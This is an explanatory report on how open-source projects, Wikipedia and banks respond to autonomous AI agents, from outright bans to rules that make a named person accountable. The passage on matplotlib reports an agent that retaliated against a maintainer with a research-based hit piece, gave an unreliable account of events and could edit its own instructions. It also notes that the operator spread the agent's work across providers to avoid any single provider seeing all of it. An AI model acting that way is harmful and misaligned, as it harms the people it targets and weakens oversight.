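# Blanket bans and graded access: how institutions respond to autonomous AI agents

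## AI agents as participants, and the range of responses

An autonomous agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions online, such as opening an account, editing a page or submitting code, without a person approving each one. Agents now turn up, mostly uninvited, in places that accept work from strangers, including open-source software projects, wikis, discussion forums, academic journals and shopping sites. Institutions' responses range from refusing anything an AI system helped to make to treating an agent's work like anyone else's. Researchers have counted these responses mainly in open source, where developers build software in public and outsiders may propose changes, because projects there publish their rules and keep a record of most submissions.

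### Agents, assisted people and bots

An agent is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser, a file editor or a command line. Its operator, the person or company that runs it, gives it a goal. The model chooses an action, receives the result and uses it to choose the next one, until it reaches the goal or stops. On GitHub, the main site for hosting open-source code, an agent might read a list of reported bugs, copy the code, write a fix, run tests and open a pull request, which is a proposed change to the project. A maintainer, often a volunteer, then reviews the pull request and decides whether to accept it. If the maintainer comments, the agent can reply and revise the change, and the operator may not have seen any of these steps.

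Scripted bots have done routine tasks on the same sites for years, following conditions that a programmer wrote in advance. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) describes bots that close a pull request when its description lacks proof of testing, or flag it when the sender's account is new and has copied an unusual number of projects within a day. Anyone who knows the conditions can predict what such a bot will do, but an agent's next step is much harder to predict. An agent's prose and code can also pass for a person's, so a maintainer cannot identify it by looking for repetitive output.

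The line between an agent and a person who uses AI is less clear. An AI-assisted contribution may be made partly or wholly with AI, but it differs from an agent's submission because a person reviews it and chooses to submit it in their own name. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) likewise classifies systems by the user's role, on a five-level scale. At level one the user is an "operator" (a narrower sense than the one above), and the system acts only when called upon. At level four the user is an approver, whom the agent consults only when it hits a failure or a risky step. At level five the user is an observer who can read the activity logs and use an emergency off switch but cannot otherwise intervene.

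Autonomy in this sense has little to do with skill. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks, distinguishes how independently of its user an agent acts from how well it performs on tests. Autonomy is partly the operator's choice, since an operator can let a weak system run unattended or make a strong one wait for permission at every step. A maintainer cannot tell from a submission which the operator chose. Most of the 30 widely used agents in the *2025 AI Agent Index* do not disclose to third parties by default that they are AI, and the index places browser agents at autonomy levels four and five.

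Some people also behave much like unattended agents. *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (Miguel de Icaza, 2026) describes contributors, called "Promptsplainers", who paste a maintainer's review comments into a chatbot and paste back whatever it produces. A rule against autonomous agents does not cover them, because a person sends each message, but a rule requiring contributors to understand their own work does.

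### Why open institutions are exposed

In a hypothetical case, Dana has four hours a week to maintain a small library that converts dates between calendars. A stranger sets an agent to fix reported bugs in 200 libraries like hers. Each fix costs the stranger about forty cents in computing, or 80 dollars in total. Each maintainer needs half an hour to read the fix, run it and check that leap years still work, or 100 hours of volunteers' time in total. If one fix in ten is sound, the stranger pays four dollars for each of the 20 accepted changes, while the volunteers spend five hours checking for each one, and many of them could have written the fix faster.

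Dana cannot skip the bad submissions, because she has to read them to learn that they are bad. Better agents would solve only part of her problem. If nine fixes in ten were sound, the checking would fall to about 33 minutes per accepted change, but eight submissions would still use up her week. Quality does seem to be rising. De Icaza estimates that about 80% of the pull requests he receives involve AI in some way, and he reports that over the past year the fixes have gone from plainly wrong to roughly right. That is one maintainer's experience with one terminal library, though it fits the general progress of the models.

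Robles and German (2026), in *You can contribute if you*, point out that before AI, most half-formed ideas never became submissions because finishing one took too much work. A finished pull request therefore suggested that the change might be good, and that a newcomer cared enough to be worth teaching even if it was poor. AI weakens both signals because it can produce the explanation, the tests and the polite replies to review as easily as the code.

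In *AI Slop and the Software Commons*, Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026) describe AI slop, or low-quality AI content produced in bulk, as a tragedy of the commons, because each contributor gains from speed while drawing on reviewing time that everybody shares. Their example is curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Its maintainers stopped paying rewards for security reports in January 2026 after plausible but unfounded AI-generated reports had taken up their time. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026) notes that slop can come from people contributing in good faith.

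Raskin and colleagues searched 10,000 popular GitHub projects for pull requests that maintainers had marked as slop in the title or with a label, and found 1,786. Contributors had opened 13 of them in September 2025 and 335 in July 2026. The total is a minimum, because most projects don't use such a label, and it comes from only 76 projects, two of which supplied about 42% of the cases. Of the 1,786, 97.9% closed without being merged, as expected, since people label what they mean to reject. The speed of closure may be more informative than the rate. Half of the unmerged pull requests closed within about six hours, and the largest single group of closures came with no stated reason. Many maintainers seem to be declining to spend half an hour reviewing such submissions.

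### Four responses

The bluntest response is a blanket ban, which shuts out a whole class of participant or content, whatever its quality or conduct. The developers of yt-dlp, a video downloader, refuse AI tools for any kind of contribution. Other projects exclude only agents. The Rust Analyzer team allows AI as a tool but refuses pull requests from autonomous agents. Matplotlib, a plotting library whose maintainer was attacked in a blog post by an agent, bars agents from posting AI-generated content.

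Far more projects accept AI work on condition that a named person takes responsibility for it. Under Mastodon's policy, the human contributor is solely responsible for the contribution. Contributors to PostHog, an analytics tool, must understand their code, test it and be ready to explain it. Projects that accept AI work often also require contributors to disclose whether, and sometimes how, they used AI.

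A third approach gives identified agents access in stages. An agent's operator declares what the agent is and who runs it, and the agent starts with low-risk actions and gains wider permissions based on its record. This is the fullest form of graded access, in which participants' permissions depend on their identity, record, disclosure or kind of action. Open-source projects have adopted only parts of it. The maintainers of Vitest, a testing framework, label wholly automated submissions "maybe automated" and close them after three days unless a real person responds. Wikipedia, whose editors have had to deal with an agent called TomWikiAssist, has a much older approval process for scripted bots.

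Finally, an institution can apply the same limits to humans and AI agents. Kilo Code's maintainers want each contributor to have no more than three pull requests open at a time. The curl project holds contributors to the same licensing and quality obligations whether or not they used AI. PocketBase went further and, because of AI spam, temporarily let only existing collaborators open pull requests, which also shut out new human contributors.

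Real rules mix these responses. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *To Ban or not to Ban?*, read the public rules and related discussions of 67 prominent open source projects and assigned each project a dominant outlook. Forty accepted AI work under special conditions of accountability and checking, 14 were prohibitionist, and 13 applied ordinary quality standards regardless of how the work was produced. These outlooks match three of the four responses fairly well, but none corresponds to giving identified agents graded access. Twenty-three projects also had a second outlook, and 43% of the projects that accept AI work on conditions refuse at least one category of it outright, such as fully generated pull requests or unverified security reports. Yang and colleagues selected projects that had explicit rules, so their shares do not show how common each outlook is across open source.

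### Two questions inside "ban or grade"

People who argue over whether to ban AI are often arguing about different things. Some mean AI output, which is text or code that a model produced, and others mean autonomous action. NLnet Labs, which makes internet infrastructure software, refuses model output in code and documentation, even if a person has carefully reviewed it. Rust Analyzer accepts model output but refuses unattended agents. A developer who drafts with a chatbot and checks every line can therefore contribute to Rust Analyzer but not to NLnet Labs. A ban on output also excludes agents, since any code they submit is AI output, but a ban on agents still lets people use AI assistance. OpenJDK, the open-source version of Java, makes a finer distinction by letting contributors use AI privately to understand and debug code but not submit what it generates.

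Restrictions also differ in what they depend on. A blanket ban applies to every member of the class. Other restrictions depend on who the sender is, though Robles and German found that only 17 of 209 projects (8%) explicitly treat newcomers differently from regulars. Five of those 17 let maintainers exempt trusted contributors from the rules on AI. A restriction may also depend on the task. LLVM, a compiler project, doesn't allow AI tools to fix the easy bugs set aside for beginners to learn on. Others depend on the kind of text. NumPy and SciPy, two scientific computing libraries, accept disclosed AI code but refuse AI-written bug reports. Robles and German explain this apparent inconsistency by how hard each is to check. Tests can expose bad code, but a report of a bug that doesn't exist looks just like a real one until somebody tries to reproduce it.

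How hard a rule is to apply depends largely on what a maintainer has to check. Enforcing a ban on AI output requires establishing where the text came from, while a cap of three open pull requests only requires counting them.

### How common each response is

The broadest hand-checked count of AI policies comes from Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, published in September. They took the 2,000 most-starred GitHub repositories that had at least 100 recorded changes and some activity in 2026. They searched these for dedicated AI policy files, passages on AI in contribution guides, and rules in the files that instruct coding agents, then read the results to remove false matches. They found 245 repositories with a policy, and adding 36 well-known projects and organisations, including the Linux kernel and the Apache Software Foundation, brought the total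 to 281.

The three researchers divided the policies among themselves and classified each by hand on six points, including whether it allows AI code and whether it requires disclosure. As a check, two of them independently classified the same 30 policies and agreed on 162 of 180 judgements, or 90%. This figure is not corrected for chance agreement, and it is easy to agree on policies that don't address a point, but it is good enough for differences as large as the ones they found.

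| Provision | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Permits or encourages AI in code | 234 | 83.3% of 281 policies |
| Forbids AI in code | 42 | 14.9% of policies |
| Forbids AI in any contribution | 15 | 5.3% of policies |
| Requires high human involvement | 189 | 67.3% of policies |
| Requires disclosure of AI use | 137 | 48.8% of policies |
| Makes the human contributor accountable | 122 | 43.4% of policies |
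| Disallows autonomous agents | 26 | 13.8% of 188 countermeasures |
| Limits the number of pull requests | 3 | 1.6% of countermeasures |

These are shares of policies, and the researchers found no AI policy for seven in eight of the 2,000 popular projects. Projects with a policy usually accept AI work if a person takes responsibility for it, and complete bans are rare.

Hora and colleagues counted 188 measures against slop, most often closing pull requests (48.4%) and banning users (20.8%). Of these, 26 disallow autonomous agents, which is about 9% of all 281 policies. But policies that require "high human involvement" also exclude unattended agents, because a person must review, understand or test the work. In an earlier study, *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, two of the same researchers, Hora and Robbes (2026), interpret the requirement the same way. So most written policies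 exclude autonomous agents, usually without mentioning them. RedMonk, an analyst firm that follows software developers, found a similar pattern in its survey of 86 organisations, *The Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source* (2026). Most of those with a formal policy permit AI-assisted work under conditions, and only a handful address agents that submit code with no human prompting.

Limits that apply to every sender are probably more common than the table suggests. Hora and colleagues looked for rules about AI, so a project that caps everyone's pull requests without mentioning AI would not appear. Their scheme has no category for graded admission of identified agents. The closest category, instructions addressed to agents, accounts for four of the 188 countermeasures, and some of those are only orders to leave.

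How often bans appear depends heavily on which projects are sampled. Hora and Robbes examined 1,000 repositories and 118 policies; 78% of the policies allowed AI and 22% discouraged it. The later study treats the rise from 78% to 83.3% as a sign that projects are not becoming more restrictive. This is weak evidence of a trend, since the samples differ and "discouraged" covers milder wording than "forbidden". Robles and German combined the same 118 policies with a volunteer-compiled list of 106 projects, 36% of which prohibit AI. That list may overrepresent bans, because people who collect policies by hand tend to notice the dramatic ones. RedMonk's survey, which its compiler describes as incomplete, has a similar weakness, though it shows bans spreading from operating-system projects such as NetBSD to desktop programs and game engines.

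These counts age quickly. Hora and colleagues also traced 92 dedicated policy files across the 10,000 most popular repositories, and 84 date from 2026. Maintainers had already revised half. In August the search engine project Meilisearch required contributors to disclose AI use; by 11 November the catalogue Open Source Says No listed it as refusing AI-generated content in outside contributions altogether. The census covers popular projects, so it provides little information about the many small ones with a single maintainer. It also covers only written rules. Hora and colleagues leave open whether contributors obey them, and whether measures such as banning users reduce slop or drive away honest newcomers.

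Institutions outside software have different concerns about agents. A journal editor needs an author who can vouch for the data and correct the record years later, and a referee may spend days on a manuscript, while a maintainer spends half an hour on a patch. People join forums largely to talk with other people, so a moderator may object to an agent's post even when it is accurate. The moderators of r/opensource on Reddit have gone further and barred AI projects (Zorz, 2026, *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them*). A shopkeeper may lose a sale by turning an agent away, but many websites apply the same blocking rules to customers' agents as to crawlers collecting content, according to a study that eCommerceNews covered in August 2026.

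## The case for banning agents outright

The case for a ban starts with maintainers' shortage of reviewing time, since a ban lets them reject an agent's submission without reviewing it. Reviewing eight submissions would take Dana a full week, but if her contribution guide bans agents and the senders' profiles show that all eight are agents, she can close them all in about ten minutes.

Maintainers who have adopted bans say they want to protect their limited time. LLVM's developers wrote their policy after noticing a rise in "nuisance contributions" during 2025, and they ask people to submit only work that justifies using "scarce maintainer time". Matplotlib's developers want to preserve "limited core developer capacity". *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, 2026), which compares the AI policies of six open-source organisations, reports that curl was receiving security reports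 at roughly eight times the normal rate when its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, stopped offering rewards for them. None of those reports proved valid, compared with more than 15% in the past. A ban on agents alone would not have solved curl's problem, though, because a person using a chatbot can also send a worthless report.

A ban also excludes good work. Defenders of bans reply that each sound fix has to be worth the time spent checking the unsound ones that came with it. That reply is convincing when one fix in ten is sound, but much weaker when nine in ten are, because an agent's patch may then be more likely to be sound than a patch from an unknown person. Dana still has time to check only eight patches, but she would want the best eight, and a ban might exclude them. As agents improve, the case for a ban has to rest more on reasons other than code quality.

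### Reasons that don't depend on quality

One reason to ban agents is accountability. Many open-source projects ask contributors to sign an agreement or certificate confirming their right to submit their code. Manita and Amari point out that an agent has no legal standing to give such a guarantee and no means of putting things right if its code causes harm. When an agent submitted code to SymPy, a Python library for algebra, in February 2026, a participant on the project's mailing list noted that SymPy's AI policy assumed that a person would be responsible, whereas with an agent "no human will be held accountable for what it's doing". An operator could accept that responsibility, so the argument is strong against agents whose operators are unknown but much weaker when maintainers can reach the operator.

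Agents also don't tire. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) quotes Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the encyclopedia's current rule on AI text, as saying that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day". Lebleu argues that an agent can do more damage than a human editor, even one using a language model. Earlier that month, a suspected bot, TomWikiAssist, had written several articles and edited others. Taken alone, Lebleu's argument supports limiting speed. A cap on daily edits would restrain both an agent that works all night and a person running a script. The argument supports a ban only if agents can get round the cap, for instance because their operators open more accounts.

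Reviewing newcomers' work is partly teaching, and teaching an agent does the project little good. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, spent longer writing up one small speed improvement, including the solution and measurements, than he would have spent making the change. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* explains that the project's maintainers prepare such tasks so that beginners can learn where little is at stake and still make a contribution they can be proud of. Even a flawless patch from an agent wastes that effort. But this argument applies only to tasks prepared for beginners. A project could address it by reserving those tasks for people, as LLVM does, and leaving its other bugs open to agents.

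Copyright is the broadest reason for a ban, because it applies even to AI output that a person has checked line by line. Open-source projects can license their code to the public only if their contributors had the right to supply it. SymPy's contributing guide, for example, requires contributors to own the copyright in their code or to include a compatible licence for it. The law on AI output is unsettled on two points. If nobody owns what a model writes, a contributor can't truthfully claim to own it, and the project may be unable to enforce its licence on those parts. If the output reproduces code from the model's training data, the project may be distributing somebody else's work without permission. A maintainer who learns this years later has to find the affected code and rewrite it.

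Some developers refuse AI code rather than take that risk. The makers of Veloren, an open-source role-playing game, presume that model output is "tainted content". The developers of QEMU, which emulates one kind of computer on another, include their refusal in their rules on code provenance. Two larger organisations, the Apache Software Foundation and the Linux Foundation, do not ban AI code, though they have some of the most detailed licensing guidance of the six organisations that Manita and Amari studied. Apache recommends that contributors add a "Generated-by" label, which would let a project trace AI code if it later became a legal problem. Like a ban, this protection depends on contributors being honest about their use of AI.

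### Bans on AI output and bans on agents

Worries about copyright support banning AI output, whoever submits it, while worries about accountability and scale support banning unattended agents. The table gives examples of both kinds of ban, with the output bans worded as Open Source Says No recorded them in October and November 2026.

| Project | What it makes | What its developers refuse |
|---|---|---|
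| Zig | Programming language | Language models for patches and pull requests |
| Servo | Web engine | Content from language models or "other probabilistic tools" |
| QEMU | Machine emulator | Contributions "believed to include or derive from" AI content |
| stb | C and C++ libraries | AI-written code and documentation, and bug reports that AI has analysed |
| MonoGame | Game framework | All generative AI content, including art |
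| pdfcpu | PDF tool | Work created "substantially" by AI |
| LLVM | Compiler | Autonomous agents, and AI work on beginners' bugs |
| Matplotlib | Plotting library | Agents that open issues or pull requests, or post comments |

The total bans vary in strictness. pdfcpu still lets contributors use AI for minor help, but at stb, someone who writes every line by hand still breaks the rule by asking a chatbot to review the code. yt-dlp and Gentoo, a Linux distribution, also have total bans. The maintainer of awesome-claude-skills, a directory on the list for add-ons to Anthropic's Claude models, refuses AI-assisted submissions simply because too many were arriving, so a ban doesn't have to reflect a general dislike of AI.

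The wording also affects how much a maintainer has to prove. QEMU's developers decline work that they believe contains AI content, and the makers of Fyrox, a game engine, reject any pull request they suspect of being AI-generated. Because suspicion is enough, these rules are easy to apply even though nobody can reliably tell AI code from human code by reading it. However, some honest contributors will lose their work to a mistaken guess. Most of these projects penalize a violation only by closing the submission, but the developer of recursion-context, a small PHP library, bans people who submit largely AI-generated pull requests.

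Bans aimed only at agents depend on who submits the contribution. Matplotlib's developers let contributors use AI tools but don't allow those tools to interact with the project directly. They also reserve the right to ban users, or report them to GitHub, for harmful use of AI. Of the six organisations that Manita and Amari compared, only matplotlib and LLVM addressed autonomous agents explicitly. The other four assigned responsibility to "the contributor" without considering contributions that no person had approved.

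### Wikipedia's rule on AI-written text

English Wikipedia's guideline of 20 March 2026 bans editors from using language models to generate or rewrite article content. Maiberg, in *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, puts the vote at 40 to 2, though other reports give 44 to 2. There are two exceptions. Editors may use a model to suggest copyedits to their own writing if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. They may also use one to help translate an article into English if, as Quartz reports, they know the source language well enough to check the result.

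The guideline replaced a much narrower one from 24 November 2025, which covered only new articles generated from scratch (quoted in Willison 2025). An editor who had a model rewrite most of an existing article would not have broken it. Earlier attempts at a broader rule had failed. Chaotic Enby, a Wikipedia administrator, explained that contributors agreed on the need for change but found the drafts too vague or too rigid, according to Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use* (2026). Hannah Clover, the 2024 Wikimedian of the Year, praised the new version for being simple and clear, but David Lovett, a veteran editor, told Adair that it was still not strict enough.

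The guideline has two reasons behind it. The first, stated in its text, is that model output often violates Wikipedia's core content policies. *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Jimmy Wales, the site's co-founder, made a similar point in June, saying that newer models invent facts less often but that the problem is still "very, very bad". This reason would no longer apply if models became more accurate than the average editor. Even then, the second reason would still apply. Barkeep49, an influential editor, said that it matters to Wikipedians that people write their content, and hoped that readers would come to see the advantages of a human-written encyclopedia.

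The guideline governs text, so it does not bar agents from all work on Wikipedia. Repairing broken links, for example, would not violate it, although the agent's operator would still need approval under Wikipedia's separate rules for bots. Wales also thought agents could be useful for alerting editors to niche news they would otherwise miss. The guideline's ban on generated articles does stop an agent like TomWikiAssist. Since August 2025, editors have been able to nominate suspected AI articles for speedy deletion, which avoids the usual lengthy discussion.

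### The matplotlib incident

The best-documented clash between an agent and a ban began in February 2026, when an agent running on OpenClaw, a platform for autonomous agents, opened a pull request to matplotlib. The agent used the GitHub account crabby-rathbun and the name MJ Rathbun. Willison (2026) notes that it was responding to an issue labeled "Good first issue", the same beginners' task that Shambaugh had carefully written up. The agent replaced one function with a faster equivalent in three places and reported that this cut the operation's running time by 36%, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds.

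Shambaugh closed the pull request under matplotlib's existing rule against agents, commenting that the issue was for human contributors. The agent then searched GitHub for his past work, found that the project had accepted a 25% speed improvement of his, and published a blog post accusing him of hypocrisy, insecurity and gatekeeping. It linked to the post from the closed pull request. The agent's second post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), logs the episode and lists lessons including "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back". The log places everything within two hours, but Manita and Amari date the pull request to 9 February and its closure to 11 February, so the agent's account is unreliable even on simple matters.

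Its main argument was that maintainers should judge code on its merits and ignore who wrote it, which is the purest form of the objection that bans exclude good work. But after further discussion the maintainers decided that this patch's gain was too fragile and too dependent on the machine running the code, and Shambaugh says they would not have merged it anyway. Rejecting the patch for that reason could have avoided a quarrel about identity, but somebody would first have had to do the technical analysis for a contributor with nothing to learn from it, and the rule exists to save maintainers that work.

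Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, mostly when people had followed a link to its post without reading his account or the full discussion. The technology site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had invented, and later withdrew the article.

Shambaugh reports in a later instalment of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The operator had told it to find bugs, fix them, open pull requests and blog about the work, and had then largely left it alone. When the agent reported comments on its pull requests, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator had also switched between models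 from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

The agent's personality file was short and in plain English. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down" for when it was right. Nothing in it directed the agent to attack anyone, and its only limits on the agent's conduct were warnings not to be unpleasant or leak private information. The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when some lines had appeared. According to The Decoder, the operator denied ordering the post or reading it before publication, and apologised. Shambaugh found the apology half-hearted. The operator had kept the agent running for six days after the attack and never explained why.

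It is uncertain whether the agent acted alone. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that it wrote the post without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a person wrote it while posing as an AI. He bases the first figure partly on 59 hours of continuous activity and on research and writing too fast for a person. These are his own estimates, and he was the target of the attack. 404 Media warned that people were exaggerating what agents could do, pointing to Moltbook, a social network for agents where much of the activity clearly came from humans. The case for accountability applies either way, because an unnamed person ran the agent and nobody has publicly held that person responsible.

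The incident is weaker evidence that bans keep agents away. Matplotlib's rule was already in force and did not prevent the submission. A ban deters only operators who read it or agents that act on it, and this operator had told the agent to find projects for itself. Defenders answer that the rule is also useful after a submission arrives, because a maintainer can close it at once for a reason the project has already published. Manita and Amari find that matplotlib's was the only one of the six policies they examined that maintainers enforced against the agent. When the same account submitted code to SymPy, contributors recognised it and rejected the work, but found that their policy didn't cover agents. Manita himself proposed an amendment the next day. The project closed it unmerged in March, and the related issue was still open in May.

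Maintainers can close an agent's pull request quickly only if they recognise the agent. Rathbun was easy to spot because its profile carried crustacean emoji associated with OpenClaw. An operator who cared more about getting code merged than about running an experiment could have removed them, and a ban gives such operators a reason to do so.

### Banks and their customers' agents

An agent that logs in to a bank for a customer is in a different position, because someone with a right to use the account sent it. In October, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that major US banks were finding third-party agents inside customers' accounts. Customers had usually given the agents their usernames and passwords, which most banks' terms forbid. Morgan Stanley had begun to block such agents from its platforms, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi were restricting them. Other banks were rewriting their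 terms of service.

The banks say they worry about losing control over money. An agent with a customer's login can do whatever the customer can, including buying things and moving funds. People familiar with the matter told Mills that some agents had contacted call centres or seemed to act without instructions. Many banks can't tell whether a customer directed a particular action. One executive said the bank struggled to tell one agent from another, or an authorised agent from one that had got into an account without permission. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson, however, said the bank had not observed rogue agents on its platforms. The alarm comes mostly from unnamed sources, and the article gives no count of incidents or losses.

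Several of the arguments for a ban are weaker for banks. If a maintainer refuses an agent's patch, the stranger who offered it loses little, but a bank that refuses an agent prevents a customer from managing their own money in the way they have chosen. Accountability is also less of a problem, since the bank knows who the customer is and can hold them to a contract. No volunteers have to review the agent's work, and nobody is trying to train it. However, a bad patch does no harm until somebody merges it, while a mistaken transfer may be hard to reverse. The bank may also have to work out whether the customer, the agent's maker or the bank itself should bear the loss.

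Unlike maintainers, banks also have a commercial reason to be wary of agents. They earn money from deposits that customers leave in accounts paying little interest, and an agent can watch for better rates and move the money. Bloomberg's *McKinsey Says Bank Profits Face Possible $170 Billion AI Hit* (2025) covered a forecast by the consultancy McKinsey that banks could lose up to that amount if they failed to adapt. Pradip Patiath, a senior partner there, gave the example of an agent telling a customer that moving their money would save $2,000 a year, which is equal to four percentage points of interest on $50,000. A ban would protect customers from faulty transfers, but it would also protect the bank's profits by blocking transfers that benefit customers. This doesn't mean the security concerns are insincere, but it is a reason to look closely at which actions a bank blocks.

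The banks have so far stopped short of a complete ban. Several executives told Mills that customers will want to use agents and that the industry needs a middle ground, although they think being permissive is too risky for now. Most banks have authorised read-only access or are moving towards it, which would let an agent see balances and transactions but not act on them. They already give budgeting apps such as Quicken this kind of access. An agent could then tell a customer about a better savings rate, but the customer would have to log in and move the money.

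## The case for allowing AI work that a named person answers for

Maintainers who accept AI-assisted contributions set rules for the person who submits the work and let that person choose the tools. Under such a rule, Dana needs a contributor who can explain a fix to her calendar library, had the right to submit it, and will repair it if it breaks leap-year handling. She does not need to know whether a chatbot wrote it. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, holds this view strongly. In Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026), he compares a ban on AI to taking away developers' text editors to prove that they can write without mistakes, and expects developers simply to "understand what they are doing".

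Allowing AI work that a named person answers for lets institutions accept good work that a ban would exclude. The maintainers of Linebender, a family of graphics projects, complain that models imitate careful contributors so well that reviewers feel pressured to give more feedback than the sender's effort deserves. They still decided against a total ban because agents can produce high-quality code.

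### What each part of the rule is for

Most of these rules first require people to understand the work they submit. Under the Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, contributors must also be able to defend that work, and maintainers may reject it without a detailed review if they can't. This saves maintainers time. Dana could spend two minutes asking why a patch treats the year 1900 differently from 2000, and close the pull request if she gets no sensible answer. Testing the patch would have taken her half an hour.

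Linux kernel contributors take legal responsibility for each patch by adding a "Signed-off-by" line with their name. The line certifies, under the Developer Certificate of Origin, that they have the right to submit the code. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding this line, because only humans can legally make the certification. If somebody later finds copied code in the kernel, its developers know who vouched for it and can check that person's other patches. LLVM's developers also hold contributors responsible for copyright, and they remove infringing code whether or not a model reproduced it.

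Disclosure helps a reviewer decide how to review the work. Under the kernel guidelines, contributors should name their tools, say which parts the tools affected, describe the testing, and include the prompts if a few prompts produced most of the code. A maintainer can then ask for more tests, review the patch more closely, or put it at the back of the queue.

Some projects also require a human to explain the code. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organisation that maintains its own open-source tools, accepts AI-assisted code from contributors who understand it but requires a human to write the comments and documentation. Its staff say that model-written code looks human and can contain hidden bugs, which makes it exhausting for small teams to review. Contributors who have to explain the code in their own words are more likely to notice that they don't understand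 it, and their explanation gives reviewers something to check the code against.

### How projects write the rule

LLVM's policy is one of the most detailed. It covers design proposals, vulnerability reports and review comments as well as code. Contributors must read and review all model output before they ask anyone else to look at it, and they should be able to answer questions about it. Manita and Amari consider this more demanding than the human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems, because the Act requires only that people be able to oversee a system. They also take the policy to mean that contributors must answer without consulting the AI. LLVM's policy discourages people from passing reviewers' comments to a model, but it does not explicitly require them to answer without AI. Ghostty, a terminal program, does require contributors to be able to explain their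 changes "without the aid of AI tools".

LLVM's maintainers judge whether a contribution is worth more to the project than the time it takes to review, and call one that isn't "extractive". They do not have to prove that the contributor broke the rule. A maintainer who suspects a breach pastes in a standard reply asking the contributor to justify the work. If the contributor can't make it more valuable or easier to review, moderators can lock the conversation. An LLVM contributor under suspicion therefore gets a chance to answer, whereas QEMU's developers can reject a patch because they believe it contains AI content.

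Projects under the OpenInfra Foundation, which supports the cloud software OpenStack, label work by how much an AI tool contributed. They use "Assisted-By" for lighter help and "Generated-By" for work that a tool largely produced, so unlabelled work is in effect classed as human-written. OpenInfra took "Generated-By" from Apache, which had introduced it as a voluntary practice in June 2023, and made it mandatory. Manita and Amari point out that this is contrary to the usual expectation that rules loosen as they spread.

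### The Linux kernel's disclosure tag

The Linux kernel's maintainers have changed their minds about disclosure twice in a year. At a summit in late 2025, they agreed that a human must be accountable for every patch, that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome, and that contributors should disclose their tools. Kernel developer Sasha Levin promised to document this but didn't commit to enforcing it, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). The document came out with Linux 7.0 and asked contributors to add an "Assisted-by" tag with the agent's name and the model's version.

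In July 2026 Christian Brauner, a kernel maintainer, proposed shortening the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM". Brauner argued that naming models gave software companies free advertising and reviewers almost no useful information. Jeff Layton, another developer, wanted to drop the requirement altogether, because not every contributor followed it and nobody had explained what the information was for. Jonathan Corbet (2026), who posted Brauner's change for approval, was nervous about setting policy without a consensus. Corbet also noted that at least one maintainer was removing the tags before applying patches. The shorter tag went into the kernel's documentation.

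The maintainers soon decided to drop the tag, at their summit in Prague on 8 October. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) gives the figures behind Levin's proposal to remove it. About 10% of the 18,533 changes in the forthcoming Linux 7.3 carried the tag, although developers believed that AI use was much wider. Some contributors had never heard of the requirement, and others left the tag out deliberately. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer who had wanted to keep the tag, now supported its removal. By 16 October the maintainers had not yet merged the change.

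The decision was narrower than headlines about undeclared AI code suggested. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, quotes the Linux news site LWN as reporting that maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch. They want this in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches, but no longer need it in the changelog, which stays with the code permanently. The kernel's other AI rules remain, including the rule that contributors are fully responsible for what they submit.

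A note in the cover letter helps the reviewer who reads it that week, but a tag in the permanent record would also help a developer who, three years later, wants to find every AI-assisted change in a faulty part of the kernel. LPAR objects to moving the information for this reason, and also fears that the kernel's developers will be unable to enforce its licence if nobody can tell which parts a model wrote. The worry about tracing faults is reasonable, but a tag on a tenth of the changes was already a poor index of AI code. The tag also did not record which lines a model had written, so it could not have settled the copyright question. LLVM's developers made the same choice from the start and state that their labels are meant to help reviewers, not to track generated code.

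### Where permission stops

A rule that requires a responsible person allows broad use of AI assistance but rules out full autonomy. LLVM's ban on unattended agents, for example, covers GitHub's @claude agent and review tools that publish comments nobody has checked. The project's council has so far approved one exception, a bot that uses language models to help maintain some of LLVM's build files.

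The kernel's instructions for AI tools permit nearly autonomous contributions. An assistant looking for bugs should try to reproduce each one, write a fix, test it, describe it and report what it could not do. It must then leave the result for a person to review and "must never send anything itself". The same patch can therefore be accepted or refused depending on whether a person reviewed it before it went out.

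Having to read the work makes it much slower to submit in bulk. If the stranger who sent fixes to 200 libraries like Dana's had to read each one as carefully as a maintainer does, they would spend 100 hours as well as 80 dollars, and few people would do that to submit work that is mostly wrong. The maintainers of Kyverno, a tool for setting rules on computer clusters, wrote their AI policy after somebody opened 20 pull requests in 15 minutes, according to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF). That is 45 seconds each, too little time to understand a change unless the sender had read them all beforehand. Kyverno's founder, Jim Bugwadia, sums up the principle as "Own your commit" (a commit is a recorded change to the code).

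### Journals, preprints and conferences

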